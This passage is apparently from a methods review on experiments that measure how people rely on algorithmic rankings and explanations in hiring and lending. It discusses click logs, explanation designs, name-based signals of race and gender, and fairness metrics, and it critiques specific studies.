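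The paper's text also describes combinations with a large mean normalised rank as having high position bias. This contradicts the paper's own definition, under which a large value means that people chose from lower down the list. The wording is probably a slip, since the results make much more sense if the "high" group is the one that chose from the top.

### What participants opened

People's choices alone often don't show whether they considered the other candidates, but software can record which profiles they opened. Two papers from the University of Graz analyse such records. In *Check the box!*, participants made shortlists for two jobs and could find the planted errors only by opening the profiles. The other paper is *The application of AI in digital HRM*, by Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024).

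The two papers almost certainly describe the same participants. Both report 93 people with an average age of 23 and a standard deviation of 3.89, and the same shares of women, students and psychology students. They also used the same jobs, the same kinds of errors and the same software. Malin and colleagues cite the other paper as earlier research and don't mention shared data. The two are best treated as one experiment analysed twice, because counting them separately would overstate the evidence.

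The experiment had a 3 × 2 design that varied the instructions and the display of each applicant's suitability. A control group learned only how the dashboard worked. A second group also read the warning about errors. A third read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards. The opening screen showed suitability either as one percentage or as separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. From there, participants could open a profile, then more detailed pages, and finally a transcript of the applicant's conversation with a chatbot.

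The number of detailed pages a participant opened correlated at 0.49 with the number of suitable applicants they chose for the first job, and at 0.34 for the second. Opening transcripts correlated more weakly, at 0.18 and 0.22.

The warning about errors had less consistent effects. For the first job, the warned group opened about 15 detailed pages on average and the control group about eight. For the second, the warned group spent 32 seconds on the transcripts and the control group 15. But Kupfer and colleagues compared nine indicators of checking for each job, and only four of the 18 comparisons between these two groups were significant. All four p-values were around 0.03 or 0.04, so none would remain significant after correction for the number of tests. The warned group even spent less time than the control group on the main profile pages.

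The warned group also did not choose clearly better applicants. It picked an average of 4.39 suitable applicants out of five for each job, while the control group picked 4.10 for the first and 4.46 for the second. Scores this high left little room for improvement. The warned group rated its own decisions more highly, but two of the four questions used for that rating were about whether participants had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the assessments unchecked, so the rating partly measured checking.

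The reminder about responsibility, which hadn't increased checking, had no detectable effect on choices. Kupfer and colleagues point out that people in an experiment may already expect someone to evaluate them, so a reminder may add little. The display on the opening screen made no clear difference to choices either. Participants who saw a single percentage spent less time on that screen but didn't check the profiles any less.

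Kupfer and colleagues also removed four people who finished both tasks unusually fast. This is a normal precaution against careless answers, but those four may have relied on the ratings more than anyone else.

### Three ways of searching

Malin and colleagues looked at the order and spread of the clicks. With 93 participants and two jobs, they had 186 records. In 31 of these, the participant opened no profiles and decided from the opening screen. Thirteen people did this for both jobs and five for the first job only. All 31 selections contained at least one error.

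These 31 records are the experiment's clearest sign of reliance on the algorithm. The participants had only the algorithm's ratings and a few keywords to go on, so they can't have chosen someone by reading the CV carefully. But a participant who just took the first five names would leave the same record as one who trusted the ratings.

In the other 155 records, some participants spread their views evenly over the applicants and others kept returning to a few. Malin and colleagues measured this with the standard deviation of views per applicant, which is lower when views are spread more evenly. Participants with more even searches chose better applicants, partly because they also opened more profile pages. Neither the warning nor the reminder about responsibility changed this relationship. The evidence is less precise than reported, because the 155 records come from 80 people and the regression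 appears to treat them as independent.

For the first job, 36 participants viewed the applicant ranked first more than any other, and for the second job 20 did. An even spread over ten applicants would give roughly nine. Malin and colleagues interpret this uneven attention as status quo bias, a preference for the option already in place, and as a sign of over-reliance on the AI. They recommend that software show applicants in random order or as an unordered group.

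The recommendation is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it. Every participant saw a ranking, so no comparison group searched a shuffled list. Someone who reads from the top would view the first applicant most, even with no opinion of the algorithm. So would someone who uses the first strong candidate as a reference, as some recruiters Fabris and colleagues interviewed did. Returning to a profile may even be a sign of doubt.

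### Whether opening a profile shows scrutiny

A participant who never opens a profile can't have checked it, but opening one doesn't prove that they read or understood it. Time spent is also weak evidence of careful checking, because people can take longer when the task is harder and still do worse. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, found that when the best search result was low on the page, people searched for longer and were still less likely to find it. Pan and colleagues likewise found that students examined results more closely when the researchers had made the ranking worse, but were less successful than with the normal ranking.

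Records are more informative when the researcher combines them with a planted error. Suppose the algorithm ranks an applicant second although the profile shows they lack an essential qualification. A participant who shortlists this applicant without opening the profile has not checked the ranking. One who opens the profile and then rejects the applicant has probably noticed the problem. One who opens it and still shortlists the applicant may have deferred to the algorithm, overlooked the missing qualification or decided it didn't matter. Asking participants at the end what the profile contained would help distinguish these explanations.

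If a participant never opens the profile of an underrated applicant near the bottom, the researcher needs a different check, which is to look at what else the participant opened. A participant who opened only the first four profiles and chose from those probably stopped early, while one who opened several profiles further down but skipped this one may have been put off by the low rating. The distinction is clearer if the display order differs from the algorithm's order, because a low rating then doesn't always mean a low place on the page.

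Recording clicks can change participants' behaviour, because the software can log an opened profile only if its details are hidden at first. In the experiment by Fabris and colleagues, hiding the details reduced choices from the bottom half of the list by five points. An experiment meant to detect neglect of lower-ranked candidates may therefore cause some of it. Eye-tracking works with full profiles, but it needs special equipment and usually a laboratory. A cheaper option is to show full profiles to a random part of the sample, without recording clicks, and check whether these participants choose from the same places in the list as the others.

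## Adding and varying explanations

Participants who open a candidate's profile still have to know what to look for, and an explanation of the algorithm's ranking might help them. But Fok and Weld reviewed earlier experiments and found that explanations may make people more confident and more convinced that the AI is useful without improving their decisions.

### The main kinds of explanation

Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, mocked up a recruiter's dashboard with three ranked candidates and explained the ranking in three ways.

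One version listed the features that mattered most for each candidate, such as "expected salary" and "work experience". Many tools also give each feature a weight. SHAP, a widely used method, calculates a feature's weight by averaging how much the score changes when that feature is added to every possible combination of the other features. For a text such as a CV, the tools usually highlight the influential words.

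Another version gave counterfactuals, which are changes that would have led to a different result. For example, the candidate in third place would have come first with five more years of experience. The last version gave the general criteria behind the ranking: over five years of experience, an expected salary below €50,000 and additional qualifications. These criteria are the same for everyone, so recruiters have to work out how they apply to each candidate.

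An explanation can also consist of past cases similar to the one being decided. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) describes a tool that shows a loan officer past customers who resemble the applicant and whose repayment records match the prediction. This can make a prediction easier to picture, but an officer who sees only matching cases doesn't learn how many similar customers had a different outcome.

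Finally, a ranking might come with a statement of uncertainty, such as "this candidate's true place is probably between second and fifth." Recruiters can then see which placements are uncertain, but not the reason for the uncertainty.

### Explaining a place and explaining a comparison

A recruiter may want to know why a candidate scored well, or why one candidate is above another. These questions can have different answers. Suppose an algorithm awards three points per year of experience, five per matching skill and ten for a certificate.

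| | Candidate X | Candidate Y | X minus Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 8 years (24 points) | 4 years (12 points) | +12 |
| Skills | 5 skills (25 points) | 6 skills (30 points) | −5 |
| Certificate | Yes (10 points) | Yes (10 points) | 0 |
| Total | 59 | 52 | +7 |

Skills contribute the most points to both scores, so an explanation of either score would list skills first. But Y has more skills than X, and X ranks higher only because of experience. A recruiter who can interview only one of them needs the last column, which isn't in either candidate's explanation.

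Candidate Y would overtake candidate X with three more years of experience, but would also move up if X withdrew. A counterfactual explanation of a candidate's rank can therefore become wrong even if nothing about that candidate changes.

Explaining every comparison is impractical, since ten candidates make 45 pairs. A researcher could explain only the nine pairs of adjacent candidates or let participants choose which two candidates to compare. The choice should suit the task. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about a paper by Guo, Ustun and a co-author, argues more generally that explanations should be designed and evaluated for a specific use.

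### Changing only the explanation

To measure the effect of an explanation, the researcher has to keep the ranking the same. This is easy when one group gets an explanation and another gets none, but harder when comparing explanations from two real models, because different models usually produce different rankings.

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) avoided this problem in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They trained two models to tell professors from teachers by their online biographies. One model used task-relevant words such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other used words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "wife". They then selected 14 biographies on which both models made the same recommendation with similar probabilities. Only the highlighted words differed between the two groups with explanations, which saw the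 same biographies, advice and style of highlighting.

Explanations should also match in length and layout, because extra text or colour can make people slow down whatever it says. *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), the registered plan for a lending experiment, describes three versions of an explanation. The first vaguely describes how a neural network predicts risk, the second adds the borrower's financial factors, and the third also adds race and gender. Because each version is longer than the one before, a difference in their effects could come from the added facts or the added length. The plan includes a better-matched control for the borrowers' descriptions, which replaces race and gender with whether a phone number is odd or even.

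Another useful control is a meaningless explanation, such as "The algorithm compared this candidate's details with the requirements of the job." Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Eiband and others in which such "placebic" explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. Suppose 60% of participants follow a flawed ranking with no explanation, 68% with a meaningless one and 69% with a real one. Nearly all of the increase then comes from the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

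A researcher who crosses explanations with sound and flawed rankings to test discernment also needs to match the number, length and tone of the reasons given for each ranking. Otherwise, participants may recognise the flawed ranking by its odd explanation without checking any candidates. The wording can't be identical, since the explanation for a flawed ranking has to include some reason for the misplaced candidate's position.

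### Real reasons and written ones

An explanation is faithful if it describes how the model reached its result. Schoeffer and colleagues used logistic regression, a simple model whose workings are easy to extract, to make sure that the highlighted words had influenced the advice. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, also used logistic regression, for predictions about loans. Their explanations came from the model's weights but were incomplete, because participants saw only five of the 14 features the model used besides gender or university.

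A faithful explanation lets researchers test what would happen if an employer bought the software, including whether anyone understands the model's reasons. But researchers can't choose those reasons, and a model might misplace a candidate because of a dozen tiny effects that no participant could evaluate.

Researchers who write the explanations themselves can decide exactly what they reveal. For the same wrongly ranked candidate, they could cite a qualification missing from the CV to one group and a real but irrelevant hobby to another. This would show how people respond to these reasons, but not how often commercial software would give them. Kalff and Simbeck's dashboards imitated a real vendor's advertised product, but the researchers wrote the explanations instead of generating them with a model.

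Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. If an algorithm penalizes career breaks, a faithful explanation can reveal that bad reason, while an unfaithful one can give a respectable reason that the algorithm didn't use. Explanations can also be wrong when the advice is right. Casolin and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison and others on identifying birds, in which example images that disagreed with the AI's suggestion were particularly deceptive. Participants may have judged the AI by whether its examples looked right, instead of using them to check its answer.

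### Checking that people read and understood

If an explanation has no effect, participants may have ignored it. Researchers can design the task so that participants have to use it, as in the experiment described earlier that asked people to select the features the explanation had highlighted. Goyal and colleagues had participants practise on an example that showed the explanation without the AI's prediction, then asked them to justify four of every ten decisions in the main task in their own words. These steps make people more likely to read the explanation, but also make them think harder than they might at work.

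Time spent is weak evidence here too. In Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment, people took about 10 minutes without explanations and over 12 minutes with them, but the group with explanations also answered extra questions about fairness.

Excluding people who fail a check can bias the results if only one group takes the check. Chan's plan excludes anyone who can't say what their answers will decide, a question that can be put to every participant. But only people who received an explanation can fail a question about it. If the researcher drops careless readers from that group and keeps equally careless people in the control group, the explanation will look more helpful than it is. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and report the comprehension scores separately.

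### What 410 HR managers understood

Kalff and Simbeck's experiment shows why researchers shouldn't rely on participants' opinions of an explanation. They recruited 427 human resources managers in Germany and kept 410 after removing implausible responses. Each manager evaluated the dashboard first without an explanation and then with one of the three kinds, assigned at random.

The managers rated how trustworthy, transparent, comprehensible and useful each dashboard was, and whether they could act on its information. They also answered "yes", "no" or "you can't tell" to five factual statements about it, such as "The data foundation is known". The researchers divided the managers into three groups by how highly they rated their own knowledge of AI.

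Average ratings rose from 3.10 to 3.31 with important features, from 2.81 to 3.10 with counterfactuals, and from 2.85 to 3.11 with general criteria. Understanding did not follow the same pattern. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of five, without and then with an explanation.

| Explanation | Low AI literacy | Medium AI literacy | High AI literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70, then 2.48 | 2.75, then 2.95 | 1.98, then 3.35 |
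| Counterfactuals | 2.93, then 2.36 | 2.59, then 2.32 | 2.29, then 2.55 |
| General criteria | 2.73, then 2.17 | 2.68, then 2.20 | 2.48, then 2.04 |

Someone guessing at random would average about 1.7, so none of the groups understood the dashboards well. General criteria reduced the scores of all three literacy groups. Scores clearly improved only among managers with high AI literacy who saw the important features.

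That improvement is probably overstated. Before the explanation, these managers scored lower than the other two high-literacy groups, which had seen the same dashboard and averaged about 2.4. Measured from that level, the gain is about 1 correct answer rather than 1.4. Kalff and Simbeck also noticed the unusually low starting score.

The declines are uncertain too. Fatigue may explain part of them, because everyone saw the plain dashboard first and no group evaluated it twice. An explanation can also change the right answer to a statement from "you can't tell" to "yes" or "no", so the questions may not have been equally hard both times. Of the nine comparisons in the table, only the gain just described and the medium-literacy group's decline with general criteria would clearly remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

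The experiment measured understanding, not reliance, because the managers never chose a candidate. Still, a vendor who collected only the ratings would have concluded that all three explanations worked.

### Right and wrong advice about CVs

Cecil and colleagues tested explanations of AI advice on hiring decisions. Three of their five experiments, all with students, compared explained advice, unexplained advice and no advice. Participants judged whether each of 16 applicants was suited to head quality management at a car company. Half the applicants met the criteria, and the AI's advice was right about 75% of the time.

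In one experiment, 328 students had a minute per CV, and the explanation coloured the words that had supposedly influenced the AI. The colours didn't significantly affect accuracy or how much accuracy depended on whether the advice was correct. The researchers wondered whether participants had been too rushed to use the colours, so they repeated the experiment with 143 students and no time limit. Participants then followed correct advice more often when it came with colours, but they didn't follow incorrect advice significantly less often.

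This repeat was too small to rule out a useful effect. Its three groups averaged 48 people each, but the researchers' power analysis for their earlier experiments had called for at least 60 per group. Detecting a change in discernment takes even more people.

In the last experiment, with 320 students, the researchers replaced the colours with a bar for each job criterion, green if the applicant fully met it and red if not. If all the bars were green but the AI called the applicant unsuitable, the advice was probably wrong. This should have made some errors easy to spot, but accuracy still didn't improve significantly.

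Participants did rate correct advice more highly when it came with bars. When the advice was wrong, those who saw bars were more confident in their decisions than people who had received no advice. Cecil and colleagues suggest that the bars helped some people notice errors and overrule the AI with confidence. But people who accepted the wrong advice may also have become more confident, which would be harmful. Comparing the confidence of those who overruled the advice with that of those who accepted it would help show which explanation is right.

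### Perceived fairness and discernment

Schoeffer and colleagues tested whether people correct an AI more effectively when they can see that it uses gender. They recruited 600 people online and assigned them to see no explanation, highlighted task-relevant words, or highlighted gendered words. On 12 of the 14 biographies, the AI labeled women as teachers and men as professors, and it was right about six and wrong about six. Its labels for the other two broke this pattern so that participants wouldn't think the AI always followed the stereotype.

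The published percentages are consistent only with the 12 stereotyped cases. On that basis, they convert into the following rates.

| | No explanation | Task-relevant words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrode wrong advice | 50% | 46% | 51% |
| Overrode correct advice | 31% | 32% | 36% |
| Difference | 19 points | 14 points | 16 points |
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |

Participants whose explanations showed gendered words thought the AI was less fair than those whose explanations showed task-relevant words, and they overrode it more often. But the extra overrides were no more likely to be of wrong advice. Across both groups, people who considered the AI unfair overrode more of its correct advice as well as more of its wrong advice.

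Because equal numbers of recommendations were right and wrong, people who follow all advice more often gain as many correct decisions as they lose, so accuracy can rise only if discernment improves. The differences in accuracy weren't statistically significant. However, the published standard deviations and roughly 200 people per group imply a 95% confidence interval of about −10 to 0 points for the effect of task-relevant words on the measure in the difference row. A sizeable benefit from that explanation is therefore unlikely, at least for laypeople doing this task.

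Explanations changed how errors were split between women and men. Without an explanation, participants wrongly classified 41% of women professors as teachers, compared with 22% of men professors. This gap of 19 percentage points widened to 24 with explanations that used task-relevant words and narrowed to 10 with those that used gendered words. But the gap narrowed partly because participants misclassified more men professors as teachers, and overall accuracy did not improve.

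The two models gave identical advice on these biographies, so participants who rated the gendered one as less fair were judging its reasons. They may have had good grounds to object to those reasons, but fairness ratings collected this way don't show how fair the recommendations were.

### Protected attributes and their proxies

Lenders often can't use gender in their models, but a model may use a proxy for it. Goyal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice both direct gender bias and bias through a proxy. Their 350 US participants predicted whether borrowers would repay small loans on time. The borrowers' details came mostly from the lending site Prosper, but the researchers added either a gender or a university. The university was a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges.

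The researchers deliberately trained biased models. In each set of ten applicants, the AI predicted that three of five men and two of five women would repay on time, so women were 67% as likely as men to receive a favourable prediction.

Participants were more likely to call the AI unfair when the explanation showed that gender itself had counted against women, but not when it showed a penalty for attending a women's college. In both cases, explanations made people less likely to predict that women would repay, which brought their decisions closer to the AI's bias.

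Participants' comments suggest how this happened. Those who saw the weight given to the university sometimes treated it as information about quality. One wrote that an applicant "didn't go to a good college". The explanation was meant to expose a bad reason, but it seems to have persuaded some people that the reason was good.

Part of the measured agreement may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted "neutral" answers as agreeing with the AI. If an explanation made someone unsure about an unfavourable prediction for a woman and they answered "neutral", they would be counted as agreeing with the bias. Explanations also increased accuracy, but the researchers had built a link between gender and repayment into the data, so following the bias often led to the "right" answer.

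After the first ten applicants, participants learned that the AI had favoured men. Some in the university groups also learned which colleges were associated with women. These disclosures led to fairer decisions among people in the university groups who had explanations. However, every group received some disclosure, so there was no control group to show how much people would have changed just by doing the task again. People who had both explanations and disclosures also did not make significantly fairer decisions than people who had neither, so the disclosures seem mainly to have undone the harm that the explanations caused.

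### When people choose not to look

All these experiments showed participants the explanation automatically. Software often shows it only when users press a button, and some people may have a reason not to press it. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender, with real loans of $10,000 at stake. They reviewed two borrowers, one of whom the AI classed as high-risk. According to the registered plan, they could follow the AI and approve only the other borrower, or override it and approve both.

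Chan varied whether participants gained from loan repayment. According to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper, one group got a fixed $0.50 bonus while the other got $1 if the loan was repaid. Many participants could then choose whether to see the AI's prediction and its explanation.

In *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to want the prediction and 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The difference in avoidance almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' race and gender. Participants therefore seem to have avoided explanations because they preferred not to know that a profitable recommendation was discriminatory, and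 not just to save themselves some reading.

Participants who learned that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally, a rise from about 18% to 26% based on the percentages in Altiorem's summary. Participants could believe the prediction and still object to acting on it, so overriding it isn't necessarily under-reliance.

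A second experiment dealt with accuracy instead of fairness. Participants considered a loan the AI had labelled high-risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year employment gap. They stated how much they would pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because it could now show them that the AI had misjudged the gap. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose by 23.7% when Chan guided them through the reasoning.

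In an experiment on rankings, the effect of reading an explanation differs from the effect of offering one. Suppose an explanation improves discernment by 10 points among people who read it, but only 45% of users open it. The average improvement across all users is then 4.5 points. Comparing people who opened the explanation with those who didn't would not reliably estimate the effect of reading it, since the readers may have been more careful to begin with. Chan's registered design avoids this problem by assigning some people to always see the explanation, some to never see it and some to choose.

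### Whether an explanation makes checking cheaper

The best argument for explanations is that they can make advice easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) treats over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of avoiding a mistake.

Suppose a recruiter thinks that the ranking misplaces one candidate in ten, and interviewing a misplaced candidate wastes 30 minutes. If checking catches 80% of these errors, it saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 30 = 2.4 minutes per candidate, so spending four minutes reading a full CV isn't worthwhile. But if an explanation shows which certificate put the candidate near the top, and the recruiter can look for it in one minute, checking is worthwhile. If interviewing a misplaced candidate wasted 60 minutes, checking would save 4.8 minutes on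 average, and even the four-minute check would be worthwhile.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this reasoning with mazes that people could solve with an AI's help. According to Casolin and colleagues' summary of the five studies, explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easier to understand. In one study, half the participants saw only the AI's answer, while the other half also saw highlights on the maze. Everyone did some mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents, and over-reliance was lower with the larger bonus.

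Mazes are an especially favourable case for explanations because a person can trace a highlighted route and see whether it works. Highlighted words in a CV show what influenced the algorithm, but the recruiter still has to decide whether those words make someone a good candidate. The studies also measured only over-reliance, as Casolin and colleagues point out, so they don't show whether people who checked more also rejected more correct advice.

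Evidence from other tasks is mostly discouraging. Casolin and colleagues gave 274 people AI advice with feature-based explanations, similar examples, both or neither. No kind of explanation improved reliance compared with advice alone. Explanations with examples appeared to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them relied more on wrong advice.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports a lending experiment in which people followed wrong recommendations 62.0% of the time without an explanation and 62.5% with a feature-based one. The rate was 70.9% when the explanation gave the predicted outcome of each decision, such as the expected profit. A predicted profit makes the advice more vivid, but it comes from the same AI, so people can't use it to check the advice independently.

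These results fit the theory that explanations help only when they make advice easier to check, since with most of these explanations participants still had to do the hard part of the check themselves. Cecil and colleagues' bars are harder to reconcile with the theory. Comparing a row of green bars with the word "unsuitable" takes a few seconds, yet people still accepted wrong advice. They may not have thought to make the comparison, so an easy check is probably not enough unless people also have a reason to do it.

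A hiring experiment could test the theory with planted errors. One group would see the feature weights for a wrongly ranked candidate. Another would see a specific claim, such as "ranked above Y because of an accounting certificate", with a link to the relevant section of the CV. If the CV lists no such certificate, participants can discover the error in seconds. The experiment would also need errors that the claim doesn't reveal, such as the algorithm missing a stronger qualification of Y's. People who check only what the explanation mentions may catch more false claims but notice fewer omissions.

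## Handling gender, ethnicity and other protected attributes

Participants usually see a candidate's name, which suggests gender and often ethnicity. The law forbids discrimination on these protected attributes, and even researchers who aren't studying discrimination have to decide how to handle them. If the overrated candidates in a flawed ranking are all women, a participant who moves them down may be correcting the algorithm or favouring men. Researchers can hide the attributes, balance them across candidates of different quality, or vary them to see how participants respond.

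### Hiding, balancing and varying

To hide an attribute, the researcher replaces names with numbers and removes anything else that might reveal it. This suits a study of, for example, explanations, where gender would only add noise. But CVs often contain unintended cues. In *Implicit Age Cues in Resumes*, Derous and Decoster (2017) had 610 human resources professionals rate CVs and found that hints of an older age, such as old-fashioned first names and activities, led to discrimination. Leaving out the date of birth lowered ratings overall. They also cite a French trial in which organisations were less likely to invite minority applicants when CVs were anonymous. Hiding an attribute can therefore change decisions in ways the researcher didn't intend.

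Balancing means giving each group the same mix of strong and weak candidates, similar places in the list and an equal share of the algorithm's errors. This isn't always possible in a single list. The grades of the six candidates from earlier examples add up to 21, an odd number, so three women and three men can't have equal totals. If A, D and E are women, the women's grades total 11 and the men's 10. The researcher can fix this by swapping the candidates' genders for half the participants, so that women and men have the same average grade across the experiment.

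To test the effect of a protected attribute, researchers vary it, keep everything else the same, and measure how choices change. In a reliance experiment, this can show whether people correct the algorithm's mistakes equally often for each group. *Michael is better than Mehmet* describes selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype, as a reason they might not. It cites an experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which people were more likely to accept an algorithm's negative assessment when it was about someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

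In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr and colleagues varied the candidates' gender but hid their ethnicity by giving every candidate a first and last name common among white Americans.

### From CV audits to reliance experiments

The practice of varying one attribute comes from audit studies, in which researchers send employers or landlords matched applications and compare the replies. Researchers have run hundreds of these since the 1960s. In the best-known one, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs with randomly assigned names in response to job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than African-American-sounding ones. Improving the CV also raised callbacks more for White-sounding names.

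Employers in an audit don't know that anyone is studying them, so they have no reason to act more fairly than usual. But the researcher learns who got a callback, not whether an algorithm had ranked the applications or whether the employer looked at the ranking. To study reliance, the researcher needs to control what the decision-maker sees.

*Delegation in Hiring* (Cowgill and Perkowski, 2024) adapted the audit method by hiring 54 professional recruiters to evaluate 16 fictitious applications each for a software engineering job. The experiment randomised details, including race and gender, of both the applicants and the managers who would interview them. Recruiters also predicted whether the employer would make an offer and whether the candidate would accept. When deciding on callbacks, they gave about two-thirds of the weight to the employer's expected behaviour and one-third to the candidate's.

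A recruiter's choice may therefore reflect what they think a client wants more than their own opinion of the candidate. Similarly, someone who follows an algorithmic ranking that favours men may not have noticed the bias, or may assume that the employer shares it.

### What a name tells people

Researchers usually signal ethnicity with names because names appear on real CVs and don't draw attention to the study's purpose. But names can also suggest social class. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, collected 151,899 judgements of 1,000 names from 11,530 people. Americans expected people with typically Black or Hispanic names to have less education and lower incomes than people with typically White names. Even when one of the five surveys stated the person's education, respondents placed people with Black names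 in a lower social class. The gap was much smaller when the person had a degree from an Ivy League university.

If participants choose a candidate named Emily over one named Lakisha, they may be reacting to race, class or both. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers in their experiment were inferring class from names. This is compatible with people reporting impressions of class from names in surveys, since they may not act on those impressions when they have a whole CV to read.

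A name such as Lakisha can suggest class as well as race, and whether this matters depends on the research question. A researcher studying how applicants called Lakisha fare with a particular hiring tool can leave race and class combined, because employers encounter them combined. Isolating the effect of race requires names that suggest different races but the same class.

Matching names on class can weaken the racial signal. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found that people were less likely to recognise names as Black if highly educated Black mothers commonly chose them. For example, people recognised Jalen and Nia as Black names less often than DaShawn and Tanisha, which are more common among children of less educated mothers. A study that uses Jalen might therefore find less discrimination than one that uses DaShawn just because fewer participants realise that Jalen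 is Black.

Other ways of signaling a protected attribute can also influence participants in unintended ways. A photograph also shows attractiveness and age. A small male or female icon reveals little besides gender, but participants may wonder why it is there. Fabris and colleagues used foreign employers and universities to signal that someone was a recent migrant, but these also affect how qualified the person looks.

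Listing memberships on a CV makes a candidate's race harder to miss. Wilson and colleagues gave each candidate a position in a student organisation, such as treasurer of a Black student union, and membership of an ethnic association. White candidates belonged to similar student organisations without a racial label, because a White student union might have made participants think of White supremacists. This was sensible, but only the non-White candidates' CVs then named a race. Participants might have reacted to the explicit mention of race, or to the activism it suggested, as well as to the race itself.

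### Testing the signals first

Researchers can test what names suggest by asking people who won't take part in the main experiment. In *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023) published ratings of 600 full names by 4,026 people in the United States, along with software for choosing names. For each name, respondents guessed the person's race, income, education and citizenship. The data appear to come from three of the five surveys in the 2022 paper, so the two papers aren't independent evidence about class.

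On average, respondents correctly identified the race suggested by 85% of names from their own group and 71% of names from other groups. When participants misread names, discrimination usually looks smaller than it is. If participants treat Black candidates 10 percentage points worse than White ones, but 29% of participants read the Black names as White, the measured difference will be only about 7 points.

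Respondents were also about 20 percentage points less likely to think that a person was a US citizen when the name was Hispanic than when it was White. In a hiring experiment, this unintended signal might lead someone to pass over a Hispanic candidate because they expect trouble with a work permit. The researcher could prevent this by stating on every CV that the candidate is allowed to work in the country.

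American ratings of names are of limited use in other countries. *Different names, different discrimination?* describes a test in Flanders, where 990 people from the ethnic majority rated 180 Belgian, Moroccan, Polish, Turkish and Congolese names. Each person rated 10 names for ethnic origin, gender, religiosity, social class and education, so each name received about 55 ratings. Using several names per group is safer in the main experiment too, because a single name may have associations the others lack.

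### Rotating identities across the same CVs

Matching candidates on quality is difficult, so researchers often put different names on the same CV. Suppose an algorithm ranks six candidates A D C B E F, placing B too low and D too high. Half the participants see B with a Turkish name and D with a German one, and the other half see the names swapped.

| Share of participants who put B above D | No algorithm | Flawed ranking |
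|---|---|---|
| B has the German name, D the Turkish one | 90% | 50% |
| B has the Turkish name, D the German one | 88% | 35% |
| Difference | 2 points | 15 points |

The CVs and the algorithm's mistake are identical in both rows. The names make little difference without the algorithm, but with it, participants correct the mistake less often when it hurts the candidate with the Turkish name, which would be evidence of selective adherence. If the gap had also been 15 points without the algorithm, it would show discrimination that the algorithm hadn't made worse. The key quantity is again an interaction, which here is the change in the gap when the algorithm is added.

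### Concealing the purpose

People who guess that a study is about discrimination may be more careful than they would be at work. Sühr and colleagues asked participants how they had decided and read a sample of the longer answers. About 12% of these participants had tried to choose equal shares of women and men. Some had favoured one sex for one job and made up for it in another. Recruiters may do this too, but an experiment that shows the same few attributes on every profile probably encourages it.

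Researchers often give participants a cover story. Wilson and colleagues told participants they wanted to find out which AI tools behave most like people and whether such tools make hiring more efficient. They also said they had altered some candidate details for privacy, which gave participants an innocent explanation for anything odd in the CVs.

Asking participants whether they noticed a bias would reveal the experiment's purpose, so that question has to come last. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, about 60% of the participants given a biased algorithm said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the bias. Participants with more negative attitudes towards the group the algorithm penalised were less likely to notice it.

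Researchers who conceal information from participants have a duty to explain the study afterwards, which is called debriefing. They should explain what the study was about, which information was false and why they withheld the truth, and let participants ask questions or withdraw their answers. Wilson and colleagues told participants in the debriefing that the study concerned stereotypes and AI. Their published debriefing text omits the fact that the AI's recommendations were simulated, so some participants may have left believing that a real hiring tool had made them.

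### The selection-rate ratio

A group's selection rate is the share of its candidates who are chosen. The selection-rate ratio is the lower of two groups' rates divided by the higher. If 20 women and 30 men apply, and a recruiter shortlists 6 women and 12 men, the rates are 30% and 40%, and the ratio is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. The relative demographic disparity that Fabris and colleagues used is 1 minus this ratio, here 0.25.

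The ratio of women's to men's selection rates doesn't show how large the rates are. Selecting 1% of women and 2% of men gives a ratio of 0.5, and so does selecting 40% and 80%. The ratio also varies widely in short lists. With three women among ten candidates, choosing one fewer woman can change the women's rate from 33% to 0%. Adding up all participants' selections before dividing avoids this, as it does for RAIR and RSR.

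The task also limits how low the ratio of selection rates can go. If each group has two candidates and participants must choose three of the four, even the most biased participant chooses both members of one group and one of the other. The selection rates are then 100% and 50%, so the ratio can't fall below 0.5.

### Racially biased recommendations

Wilson and colleagues used nearly the same task but added an unqualified fifth candidate. Their 528 participants lived in the United States and chose candidates for either high-status or low-status jobs. The 16 occupations ranged from nurse practitioner and sales engineer to housekeeper and usher. All the candidates were men. Two of the four qualified candidates were White, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group.

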